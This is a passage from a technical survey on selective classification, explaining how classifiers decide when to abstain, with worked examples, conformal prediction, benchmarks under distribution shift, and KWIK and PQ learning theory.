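El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can achieve. They started with the case where the system must never be wrong. Their strategy keeps every hypothesis that fits all the examples and answers only when those hypotheses agree. If realizability holds, the correct rule is one of them, so a unanimous answer must be correct. They proved that no other strategy with zero risk has higher coverage. If its only hypotheses were the four rules from the earlier number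 example, the system would exclude 1,000 and abstain on 9.

How often the system abstains depends on the number of hypotheses. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with finitely many hypotheses, the share of inputs on which the system abstains shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the number of examples. With infinitely many, there may be no useful guarantee. They constructed a distribution of inputs on which any learner with zero risk must always abstain, even if the hypotheses are only classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. On other distributions, such as mixtures of Gaussians, such a learner can classify most inputs.

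The unanimity test takes little compute when the boundaries are straight. The system adds the new input to the examples with one label, then with the other, and checks each time whether a straight boundary can still separate the classes. If both labels work, the examples are consistent with either answer, and the system abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener also describe a strategy with an adjustable setting, which ranges from this strict test to answering every input and accepts some errors in order to answer more often.

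In *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), Wiener and El-Yaniv drop the assumption that some hypothesis is perfect. Their strategy aims to match the best available hypothesis on the inputs it answers. Carrying out this strategy exactly is computationally hard, so they approximate it.

### Choosing a threshold from held-out examples

Nobody can check whether all the deep networks that fit a set of examples agree. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead start from one trained network and a confidence score. They choose a threshold using labelled examples held out from training. The user sets a target error rate r* and a small probability δ of exceeding it.

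Their algorithm tries a threshold and counts the n held-out examples that pass it and the k errors among them. The observed error rate, k/n, could be low by luck, so the algorithm finds the error rate b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. Any higher rate would make so few errors even less likely. If b is below r*, the algorithm tries a lower threshold to gain coverage; otherwise it tries a higher one. This binary search takes about log₂ m steps for m held-out examples, and δ′ is δ divided by the number of steps, to account for the repeated attempts.

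Strict targets require a lot of data. With 5,000 held-out examples and δ = 0.001, the search takes 13 steps. Certifying an error rate below 1% then requires at least 943 examples to pass the threshold, even if the network gets all of them right.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network that misclassified about 6.5% of images when it never abstained. With a target error rate of 1%, it classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it classified 96% and got 4.9% of those wrong. If the score ranks inputs badly, the algorithm may find no threshold that meets the target, and then it guarantees only the looser bound it reports.

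*Learn then Test* (2021) generalises the idea by treating each candidate threshold as a statistical hypothesis to test, and applies it to ImageNet with a target error rate of 15%.

A system can have a low overall error rate and still abstain much more often on some classes than on others. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods, including on seven datasets in which one of two classes made up at most a quarter of the cases. On those datasets, when the methods were set to answer 70% of inputs, 11 of them gave the rarer class a share of the answered cases that was less than half its share of the data.

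### Learning when to abstain

A threshold added after training works with any existing classifier, but the classifier's training cannot take into account which inputs it will be able to skip. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the main reason to train the classifier and its rejection rule together. Training them together requires a specially designed algorithm and usually more computation.

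*SelectiveNet* (2019) adds a second output to the network, a number between 0 and 1, and the system answers only when this number exceeds 0.5. Training minimises errors on the examples that the network selects, with a penalty if coverage falls below a target. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) explains that a third output, used only in training, predicts the label of every example to keep the network from overfitting to the easy ones.

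Deep Gamblers, another method from 2019, adds an "abstain" class and treats each prediction as a bet. Training rewards the network according to

log(p_correct + p_abstain ÷ o)

Probability placed on "abstain" is always rewarded, but only 1/o as much as probability placed on the correct class. A larger o therefore discourages abstaining.

Early results favoured joint training. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) reports error rates on CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage of 1.9% for its new joint-training method, 2.2% for Deep Gamblers, 2.4% for SelectiveNet and 2.9% for a plain softmax threshold. But the new method's classifier was already more accurate without abstention (6.1% error against 6.8% for the plain network), and the figures for the competing methods came from their own papers.

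Pugnana and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, on 44 datasets of images and tables, and tuned every method themselves. A plain softmax threshold and an ensemble, which averages the softmax confidence of several networks, had the lowest average errors. On tasks with two classes and 70% coverage, the softmax threshold made 36% as many errors as always guessing the most common class, and Deep Gamblers made 56%. Between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best, so this does not establish that joint training is worse, but it does make a softmax threshold the sensible place to start. Joint training also doesn't directly teach the network to abstain on bicycles, since it practises abstaining only on examples of known classes.

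### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, and controls how often the set leaves out the correct one. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) explains how to turn these sets into a rule for abstaining. The split version works as follows.

1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a held-out set.
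2. Choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an input fits a proposed label. One option is the distance from the input to the nearest training example with that label.
3. Compute the score of each held-out example with its correct label. Suppose there are nine, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6.
4. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label. Count the held-out scores at least as large, add 1, and divide by 10 (the number of held-out examples plus 1). The result is the label's p-value.
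5. Keep every label whose p-value is above a chosen error rate ε.

With ε = 0.2, a label stays in the set if its distance is at most 1.1.

| New input | Distance to cars | Distance to lorries | p-values | Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatchback | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.7, 0.1 | car | answer "car" |
| Pickup truck | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4, 0.3 | car, lorry | abstain |
| Bicycle | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.1, 0.1 | empty | abstain |

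The guarantee comes from counting ranks. It assumes that the new input is exchangeable with the held-out examples, meaning that every order of the ten cases is equally probable. The new input's score with its correct label is then equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The set leaves out the correct label only if that score is the largest or second largest, which happens with probability 2/10. So the set contains the correct label at least 80% of the time, however poor the classifier is. (Conformal papers call this rate "coverage" as well, although it has nothing to do with the share of inputs answered.)

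This guarantee is an average over inputs. If nine in ten vehicles are cars and the rest are lorries, a system with a 90% guarantee could include the correct label for 95% of cars and only 45% of lorries. Using separate held-out scores for each class gives a guarantee for each known class.

Nor does the guarantee limit the error rate among the inputs that the system answers. With two classes, an empty set is always wrong and a set with both labels is always right. When the overall error rate is exactly ε, the error rate among single-label sets must therefore be

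σ = (ε − P(empty)) ÷ P(single)

Suppose ε = 0.05, no sets are empty, and 30% have a single label. Then σ = 0.05 ÷ 0.3, so one single-label answer in six is wrong, even though 95% of all the sets contain the correct label. Sets with both labels always contain the correct one, so all the errors are in the single-label sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that a user can estimate σ without labels by counting the empty and single-label sets in a large batch. The formula needs a correction when the held-out set is fixed, and the correction matters most when that set is small.

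### Doubtful cases and unknown kinds

The system abstains on both the pickup truck and the bicycle, but for different reasons. Hendrickx and colleagues call the first ambiguity rejection, because the system may be wrong about a known kind of case, and the second novelty rejection, because the case is of no known kind. Chow's rule deals only with ambiguity. To reject novelties as well, a system can filter inputs by a novelty score, with its own threshold, before they reach the classifier.

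Conformal prediction can also detect both, but only if the nonconformity score is high for novel inputs. If the score were 1 minus the softmax probability, the bicycle that got a probability of 0.97 for "car" would score 0.03, the same as an unusually typical car, so the system would answer instead of abstaining.

Held-out examples establish different things about the two thresholds because they all belong to known classes. They can be used to measure how often the system gets known cases wrong and how often it mistakes a known case for a novelty, but not how many unknown inputs it lets through. In the worked example, a bicycle at a distance of 1.0 from the nearest car and 3.0 from the nearest lorry would get the answer "car" without contradicting the guarantee, which doesn't cover bicycles. If inputs are exchangeable, no more than a share ε of the sets should be empty in the long run, so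 a large batch with far more empty sets is evidence that the inputs have changed.

### Where the guarantees need familiar inputs

Chow's rule requires correct class probabilities for the given input. It does not depend on the mix of inputs, so it would remain optimal under covariate shift if the probabilities stayed correct. It relies on familiar inputs only when a system estimates those probabilities from examples.

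The binomial formula in Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee assumes that the held-out examples and future inputs above the threshold come from the same distribution. Unfamiliar inputs that fall below the threshold don't increase selective risk. But if the method has certified a 1% error rate and bicycles then make up 5% of the inputs that the system answers, the error rate rises to about 6%. Collecting more held-out cars and lorries would not reveal the problem. A jointly trained system has no guarantee until someone tests it on held-out examples, and that guarantee depends on the same assumption.

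Split conformal prediction uses exchangeability only to establish that the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the held-out scores. If new inputs tend to lie further from the training examples than the held-out inputs did, the correct label's score will rank near the top too often, and the prediction sets will omit that label more often than the stated error rate.

When El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimity strategy gives an answer, that answer is correct as long as the correct rule is among the system's hypotheses, a condition called realizability. Unfamiliar inputs can make the system abstain every time, but they cannot make it wrong while this condition holds. Only the strategy's bound on coverage requires familiar inputs. Realizability fails for a bicycle if every hypothesis must answer "car" or "lorry", because the hypotheses can then all agree on a wrong answer.

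## How abstention thresholds fare when the inputs change

When the inputs change, a threshold set on familiar inputs can leave the system answering confidently while more of its answers are wrong, or make it abstain so often that it becomes useless. Selective risk alone does not reveal excessive abstention, because it measures errors only on the inputs the system answers.

A change in the inputs can make a system answer too often or too rarely, depending on how it affects the confidence scores. Suppose a system answers when its confidence is at least 0.8. If fog makes it mistake lorries for cars but leaves its confidence at 0.9, it will keep answering and its error rate will rise. If fog lowers its confidence to 0.6 on every image, it will abstain every time, even if most of its guesses would have been right.

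### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial images. They froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on top of it with clean images from four collections. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth.

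On clean images, abstaining on the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to about zero as the corruption got worse, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative. Part of the decline occurs because the largest possible gain falls with accuracy. If accuracy is a, abstaining on a tenth of the images can raise it by at most a ÷ 9, even if every abstention avoids a mistake. That limit is about 9 points at 84% accuracy but less than 2 points at 15%.

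The confidence ranking also got worse. Lehmann and colleagues measured how far the area under the risk-coverage curve exceeded that of a perfect ranking. This excess rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third level of cloud and 0.201 at the fifth. A random ranking has an expected excess of −a ln a, where a is the classifier's accuracy, so the excess can be roughly converted to a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. On that scale the ranking went from about 0.26 to 0.51 and then 0.71, so confidence was still informative, but much less so. Rabanser and Papernot saw the same trend on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and on tissue images from a hospital system absent from the training data.

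Lehmann and colleagues picked the least confident 10% separately in each test set, so they did not test a threshold carried over from clean images. Their confidence figures suggest that such a threshold would have done badly. Nearly every model became overconfident, and under the heaviest cloud the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.7 for two of the satellite encoders. Those two encoders must therefore have averaged around 70% confidence or higher on images they mostly got wrong.

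The classifier may stay confident on corrupted images because the corruption barely changes the encoder's features. Features from satellite-pretrained encoders changed less under corruption than features from encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs, and the classifiers using the satellite encoders made more high-confidence mistakes on the images whose features changed most (14% of test images against 6%). But the two groups of encoders also differ in architecture and training, and one satellite encoder with similarly stable features was the least overconfident of all.

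### Averages that hide failing classes

A zero-shot image model classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the candidate classes, so it needs no labelled examples of those classes. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) applied conformal prediction to three such models. They set the thresholds on 25,000 ImageNet photographs, aiming for prediction sets that contain the correct label 90% of the time, then tested the thresholds on sketches of the same 1,000 classes.

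The sets contained the correct label for about 86% of the sketches, which looks like a mild shortfall. But in 10–12% of the classes the figure was below 70%, which would almost never happen by chance if the true rate were 90% in every class. In the worst classes the sets never contained the correct label. (The worst class was already at only about 20% on familiar photographs.)

The sketches that the models classified correctly kept the average up. For those, the set contained the correct label at least 97% of the time, compared with 65–75% when the top guess was wrong. The failing classes were mostly those that the model was bad at recognising in sketches. A model's accuracy on photographs of a class barely predicted the class's result on sketches; for CLIP, the correlation was 0.14. None of the other checks that Sharma and Dutta ran on the photographs predicted the failing classes either.

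They then tried several repairs. The table gives the results for CLIP.

| Method | Sets with the correct label | Same, worst class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, from photographs | 86% | 0% | 27 |
| One threshold per class, from photographs | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| Conf-OT, which adjusts the scores using unlabelled sketches | 90% | 0% | 28 |
| One threshold per class, from labelled sketches | 91% | 75% | 39 |

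Conf-OT restored average coverage but did not improve coverage of the worst class. Raising the coverage target from 90% to 99.9% increased the worst class's coverage to 31%, but the average prediction set then contained 453 of the 1,000 labels. Larger models didn't solve the problem either. The strongest one classified 73% of the sketches correctly, but its coverage was still below 70% for 11% of classes.

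Abstaining on large sets worked better, in a limited sense. When CLIP answered only if its set had at most five labels, it answered for 47% of the sketches, and 88% of those sets contained the correct label. The user gets a shortlist for these sketches but no answer for the hard ones.

### One threshold, several kinds of change

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of the two failures, using language models that choose from a numbered list of options. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen3 on four tasks, including sorting news by topic and answering science exam questions. They set thresholds on held-out examples from these tasks, sometimes adding examples from two other tasks, and then tested the systems in nine changed environments. They did this three times, for a total of 27 tests per model.

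With a target error rate of 5%, the thresholds certified on the four familiar tasks alone made the small model abstain on every changed input, and the large model answered only 1.4% of them. SHIFT-JEV, the system Saeed and colleagues propose, also abstained on every familiar input in five of its six runs, so these abstentions don't show particular caution about unfamiliar inputs. The main cause was a shortage of held-out examples. With 60 to 350 answered examples, the observed error rate has to be below about 2–3% before the method can certify that the true rate is under 5%.

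A 10% target allowed a more useful comparison. The conformal rule in the table answers only when the prediction set has a single label.

| Rule | Answered (small, large model) | Error among answers | Tests above 10% error, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified threshold on maximum softmax | 43%, 56% | 16.0%, 7.7% | 15, 5 |
| Certified threshold on a learned score | 38%, 56% | 6.4%, 4.8% | 5, 3 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 33%, 60% | 5.2%, 6.2% | 4, 6 |
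| Conformal prediction | 54%, 74% | 24.5%, 12.1% | 14, 9 |

Conformal prediction answered the most inputs and had the highest error rate. Its guarantee does not limit the error rate among prediction sets that contain a single label. The learned score, which combines the top probability with other signals such as the number of options, did much better than softmax on the small model. SHIFT-JEV adds more signals and a detector that applies a stricter threshold to unfamiliar inputs, but the detector changed little. The error figures make all the cautious rules look better than they are, because an environment in which the system answers nothing counts as zero error.

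The averages also combine environments in which the same threshold failed in opposite ways. The next table gives results for the large model with the learned score. The accuracies are averages over the three runs, and the other figures come from one run.

| Change | Accuracy without abstention | Answered | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer requests to a bank, 77 options | 56% | 0% | – |
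| Financial news, 20 options | 60% | 0% | – |
| Requests that often fit none of the listed intents, 16 options | 86% | 0% | – |
| Exam questions from many subjects, 4 options | 71% | 67% | 16% |
| News topics in very unequal proportions | 87% | 94% | 9% |
| An extra, nearly identical wrong option | 89% | 80% | 4% |
| Correct option removed | 0% | 86% | 100% |

The system abstained on every input in the three environments with long lists of options. In one of them, it would have been right 86% of the time, because "none of the above" was among the options and the model often chose it correctly. The tasks used to set the threshold had only a few options each, so the long lists probably caused the learned score to rate every input as risky.

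The confident mistakes came from inputs that looked like the familiar ones. The exam questions had the same format as some training tasks but asked about things the model didn't know. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option but left the question unchanged, the model usually chose a wrong option with enough confidence to pass the threshold. Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm lowered the error rate on the exam questions only from 16% to 12.5%.

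Changing the proportions of the news topics did little harm, since each article still looked familiar. Detectors based on the model's confidence or features almost never flagged this change. A test that compared the mix of predicted topics with the usual mix detected it 99% of the time on the large model, with false alarms in 10% of unchanged streams.

### Removing frames from videos

An abstention threshold can still work when the model gets less information. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first with 15 to 18 frames from each video and then with 6. The model output a confidence value with each answer, and the system abstained when that value was below 0.71.

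| Frames | Error without abstention | Answered | Error among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18 | 23.6% | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

Ortiz considers this a failure because the median confidence stayed at 0.9 after two-thirds of the frames were removed. That seems too harsh, since confidence should match the chance of being right, which fell by only about four points. The threshold also kept the error rate steady, although coverage fell by ten points. Ortiz's example of overconfidence is a question about two dogs that the model got wrong with a confidence of 0.70, but the 0.71 threshold would have made the model abstain. The sample is small, though, with only 18 and 15 mistakes behind the two error rates, so a real difference of several points could have gone unnoticed.

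Ortiz's stronger evidence comes from a separate test that used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. When the model saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of its top answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. So the missing frames made the model somewhat overconfident.

### Detecting novelty and avoiding mistakes

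A system could instead look for changed inputs directly and abstain on those. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested this idea on fetal ultrasound. Their main classifier identifies whether an image shows the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They also trained classifiers on the same images to identify the scanner model, the type of image or the mother's body-mass group, and used each classifier's uncertainty as a novelty score. They trained 160 classifiers in total, five for each combination of the four tasks and eight ways of measuring uncertainty.

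The scanner classifiers were the best at detecting images from another site and images from African clinics with less advanced scanners. But when Wong and colleagues used the detection scores to decide which images the main classifier should abstain on, its own uncertainty worked better than the scanner classifiers' scores.

An image from an unfamiliar scanner can still be easy to classify. Suppose a classifier makes 5 mistakes on 100 familiar images and 15 on 100 images from a new scanner. With a perfect novelty detector, it would abstain on all 100 new images, losing 85 correct answers, and still make the 5 mistakes on familiar ones. With a score that picked out exactly its mistakes, it could abstain on only 20 images and make no errors on the rest.

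The best novelty detector also depended on what had changed. For images of other body parts from the original collection, the main classifier's uncertainty was by far the best detector, presumably because the classifier had learned to recognise anatomy.

### Scores that rank mistakes better

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) argue that a system should reject likely mistakes whatever their cause. The input may be familiar but hard, belong to an unknown class, or show a known class in new conditions. They call this generalized selective classification and judge a confidence score by a single risk-coverage curve for a mixture of all these inputs.

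They propose using the gap between the two largest logits as the score. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant never changes which class has the largest logit, but it can change which of two inputs gets the higher softmax score, as in this example.

| Input | Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum softmax, logits doubled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, −10 | 73% | 88% | 1 |
| B | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 69% | 91% | 1.5 |

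Softmax ranks A above B before the doubling and B above A after it, whereas the gap always ranks B higher. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that adjusts for the length of each class's weight vector, which makes the score a difference of distances to the class boundaries.

On a mixture of ImageNet photographs and photographs from unknown classes, most existing scores failed at the high thresholds a cautious user would choose. As the threshold rose and only the most confident answers remained, the error rate climbed back almost to its level without abstention. This did not happen with either gap score or with a nearest-neighbour score. But the gap can still be large for inputs far from all the examples. In the earlier toy classifier, the distant point (20, 10) has a gap of 20, while (2, 1), which is close to class A, has a gap of 2.

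Heng and Soh derive the ideal score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right and that it is wrong, and the best score is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) ÷ p_w(x)

where p_c is the probability density of the inputs that the classifier gets right and p_w that of the inputs it gets wrong. For any given share of correct answers rejected, a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest mistakes.

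By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right equal this ratio multiplied by the classifier's overall odds of being right. The ideal ranking therefore stays the same under covariate shift, as Chow's rule does. But the system still has to estimate the ratio for inputs unlike its examples, and the threshold that keeps the average error rate under a cap depends on the mix of inputs.

One of Heng and Soh's estimates uses the distance u from the input to nearby training examples that the classifier got right, and the distance v to those it got wrong. The score is log v − log u. If u = 1 and v = 4, the score is about 1.4. For an input far from both groups, with u = 100 and v = 101, the score is only 0.01, though the logit gap could be huge. They get their best results by adding this score, or a similar one based on Mahalanobis distance, to a score computed from the logits. In the table, 0 is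 a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

| Model and test data | Maximum softmax | Logit gap | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet and six changed versions | 0.387 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| EVA, ImageNet and three changed versions | 0.264 | 0.172 | 0.157 |
| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews by new users | 0.401 | 0.410 | 0.387 |

On images, the logit gap accounted for most of the improvement over softmax, and the likelihood ratio added a little more. On reviews, no score did much better than softmax. All these tests measure how well a score ranks inputs. Neither Heng and Soh nor Liang and colleagues set a threshold on familiar data and then checked whether the error rate stayed under a cap when the inputs changed, so a user of these scores would still not know where to set the threshold after a change.

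### Reweighting the held-out examples

Conformal prediction has a repair of its own for covariate shift, which Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). The idea is to count each held-out example according to how common inputs like it have become:

w(x) = P_new(x) ÷ P_old(x)

The p-value of a label is then a fraction. The numerator is the weight of the new input plus the total weight of the held-out examples that score at least as high as the new input does with that label. The denominator is the total weight of the new input and all the held-out examples. If the weights are correct and the change is purely a covariate shift, the original guarantee holds for the new mix of inputs.

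Suppose that seven of the nine held-out vehicles from the earlier example are daytime images and two are night-time ones, with ε = 0.2. If night-time images go from 20% of inputs to 80%, each daytime image has a weight of 0.25 and each night-time image a weight of 4. For a new night-time image, the total weight is 7 × 0.25 + 2 × 4 + 4 = 13.75. Even a label that fits worse than every held-out example has a p-value of 4 ÷ 13.75 = 0.29, which is above ε, so it stays in the set. The system can't exclude any label at night, so it keeps its guarantee by abstaining on every night-time image. With four night-time examples instead of two, it could begin to exclude labels.

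If the old process never produced night-time images, P_old(x) is zero for them and the weight is infinite, and reweighting daytime images cannot show how the classifier behaves on night-time images. The method therefore requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in use must also have been possible among the held-out examples.

The weights also have to come from data. A common approach is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its probabilities into weights. If it can separate them almost perfectly, as is probably the case for photographs and sketches, the old and new inputs overlap too little for reweighting to be much use. Sharma and Dutta did not test reweighting, and they point out that it mainly aims to restore the average, so it might not improve the worst classes. It also cannot help with new classes such as bicycles.

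### Labelling some of the new inputs

Labelled examples from the new conditions remove the need for overlap, but setting a useful threshold can take many of them. Saeed and colleagues gave their models 300 labelled training examples from each new task, kept the retrained version only if it did better, and set a new threshold with 160 more examples. On the requests that often fit none of the listed intents, the large model went from answering nothing to answering 67%, with an error rate of 3.5%. On the bank requests it still answered nothing, although it would have been right 68% of the time if it had answered. On financial news it answered 7% and got 27% of those wrong, above the 10% target.

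Separate guarantees for each class require even more labelled examples. With n labelled examples of a class, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so for a 90% target the system needs at least nine examples per class before it can exclude any label. Sharma and Dutta found that 15 labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in all, raised coverage for the worst class to only about 53%.

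## Guarantees when the new inputs can be anything

Reweighting held-out examples requires overlap between old and new inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimity strategy answers only when every hypothesis that fits the examples agrees. It makes no errors as long as the hypothesis class contains the correct one (realizability), but it may abstain every time. In KWIK learning, the system receives the correct answer after each abstention, which limits the number of abstentions. In PQ learning, the system receives no correct answers for the new inputs, but it sees a batch of them before deciding which to reject.

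### Knowing what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning as a series of rounds against an opponent. The opponent picks the correct rule from the learner's hypotheses, then presents inputs one at a time, in whatever order is hardest for the learner. For each input, the learner either answers or outputs "don't know", and after a "don't know" it sees the correct answer. A run fails if the learner gives even one wrong answer, and the probability of failure must stay below a small δ. The number of "don't knows" must also stay below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

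With n deterministic hypotheses and noise-free answers, the unanimity strategy abstains at most n − 1 times. The learner abstains only when at least two of its remaining hypotheses disagree about the input, so learning the correct answer eliminates at least one of them. The correct hypothesis is never eliminated, so after n − 1 abstentions it would be the only one left.

This run uses the four rules from the earlier number example, where the correct rule is "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". A dash marks a rule that the learner has already eliminated.

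| Input | Odd | Odd, 3 to 19 | Prime, 3 to 19 | Only these four | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | yes | no | no | no | don't know |
| 1,000 | – | no | no | no | no |
| 9 | – | yes | no | no | don't know |
| 7 | – | – | yes | no | don't know |
| 11 | – | – | – | no | no |

The learner abstains three times, the most that four hypotheses allow. If 9 had come first, two abstentions would have been enough.

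The bound depends on the number of hypotheses rather than the number of possible inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where a fight breaks out whenever one patron, the instigator, is present without another, the peacemaker. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups, so a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might abstain 1,024 times. But there are only 90 hypotheses, one for each choice of instigator and peacemaker, so the unanimity strategy abstains at most 89 times.

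A learner can also succeed with some infinite sets of hypotheses. Suppose the cost of a road is a weighted sum of three features with unknown weights, and the learner has seen a road with features (1, 1, 1) that costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) that costs 1. It can be certain that a road with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2, because every set of weights that fits the first two roads gives that answer, but it cannot determine the cost of (0, 0, 1). With d features and no noise, such a learner needs to say "don't know" at most d times. In Li and colleagues' example, a learner that guesses plausible weights instead estimates the cheapest route at 14 when it costs 12, so it keeps taking a route that costs 13 and never discovers its mistake.

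### What the KWIK guarantee costs

Noise makes the bound much larger, because one noisy answer can't rule out a hypothesis. If a learner could observe a coin's probability of heads directly, it would need to say "don't know" only once. If it sees only the results of tosses, the bound is 185 for estimating that probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. For weighted sums of d features, the bound grows from d to roughly d³ ÷ ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error.

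Some very simple rules can also force a KWIK learner to abstain many times. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider rules that accept exactly one string of b bits, like a password. A learner that may make mistakes can answer "no" to everything until its first mistake reveals the string. A KWIK learner must abstain on every string it has not seen, up to 2ᵇ − 1 times, which is over a million for 20 bits. Rules that require several features to be present together have a similar problem. With v features, a learner that guesses makes at most v + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain on the order of 2^(v/2) times.

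With a million hypotheses, permitting one mistake reduces the worst case from 999,999 abstentions to about 1,414. In the basic version, the learner starts with n hypotheses, follows the majority of those remaining when fewer than √n disagree with it, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention then eliminates at least √n hypotheses, and a mistake leaves fewer than √n to rule out by further abstentions. This gives at most 2√n abstentions, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces that to about √(2n). With two mistakes permitted, 300 abstentions are enough. However, the opponent chooses where the mistakes happen, so permitting them doesn't help when a single error could be disastrous.

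The KWIK guarantee also depends on realizability. Without it, the learner can settle on a wrong rule and get no more corrections, because it sees correct answers only after saying "don't know". Li and colleagues left this case open. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, allowed hypotheses that only approximate the truth. They showed that efficient learners of this kind still give efficient reinforcement learning, but that learning can be "substantially slower" even for simple problems.

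Finally, KWIK learning needs someone to supply the correct answer after every abstention, as do agents that query a mentor while acting.

### Few errors on new inputs, few rejections of old ones

PQ learning, which Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced, needs no answers for the new inputs. The learner gets labelled examples from a distribution P and unlabelled inputs from a distribution Q, which can be anything. The correct answer for a given input stays the same, so this is covariate shift with no requirement of overlap. The learner outputs a classifier h and a set of inputs that it accepts. With high probability, it must achieve

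Pr_Q(accepted and wrong) + Pr_P(rejected) ≤ ε

It may seem odd to count rejections on P when the system will be used on Q. But no learner can promise to reject few inputs from Q. If every example shows a vehicle by day and every new input shows one by night, the examples may not determine any of the new answers, and a careful learner has to reject them all. Counting rejections on P still rules out the useless strategy of rejecting everything. It also limits rejections on Q to the extent that Q resembles P:

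Pr_Q(rejected) ≤ Pr_P(rejected) + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The bound holds because one can draw an input from Q by drawing one from P and then changing it with probability TV(P, Q). The resulting input is rejected only if the original would have been rejected or the change caused the rejection.

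Suppose night-time images go from 20% of inputs to 80%, and the learner rejects 1% of P. The total variation distance is 0.6, so it rejects at most 61% of Q. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a bound that is much tighter here. Among inputs that are at most Λ times as common under Q as under P, those the learner rejects make up a fraction of Q that is at most Λ times its rejection rate on P. Night-time images have become four times as common, so the learner rejects at most 4% of Q. If P contained no night-time images, this second bound would not limit how many of them the learner rejects.

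The error in the definition is the share of all new inputs that the learner answers wrongly, whereas selective risk is the share of answered inputs that it gets wrong. If a learner rejects 98% of Q and has an error of 1%, half its answers are wrong.

The rejected inputs are also mostly of kinds that the examples left out. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning to classify people's gender from photographs, a task where commercial systems trained mostly on light-skinned faces have been very inaccurate on dark-skinned ones. Rejecting some groups more often than others can also do harm, and they recommend collecting more varied examples or not using machine learning at all.

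### An interval on a line

Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for numbers in some unknown interval and "no" for all others. The examples are 1 (no), 5 (yes), 8 (yes) and 12 (no). Every interval that fits them includes everything from 5 to 8 and excludes everything up to 1 and from 12 upwards. The learner can abstain on the numbers between 1 and 5 and between 8 and 12, and answer the rest with no errors whatever Q is. With more examples, these gaps narrow, so the learner abstains on little of P.

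Now suppose the examples are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and all are "no". The correct interval could be inside any gap between them or beyond either end, so the unanimity strategy abstains on every new number, including those from P.

Seeing the new inputs solves this problem. Suppose there are 100 of them, where 60 fall between 6 and 7 and four fall in each of the other ten gaps (counting the two ends). The learner rejects everything between 6 and 7 and answers "no" everywhere else. The correct interval contains none of the examples, so it fits inside a single gap. The learner makes no errors if that gap is the rejected one, and at most four otherwise.

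### How Rejectron works

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, extends this reasoning to any set of yes-or-no hypotheses. It takes n labelled examples, n unlabelled new inputs and a tolerance ε.

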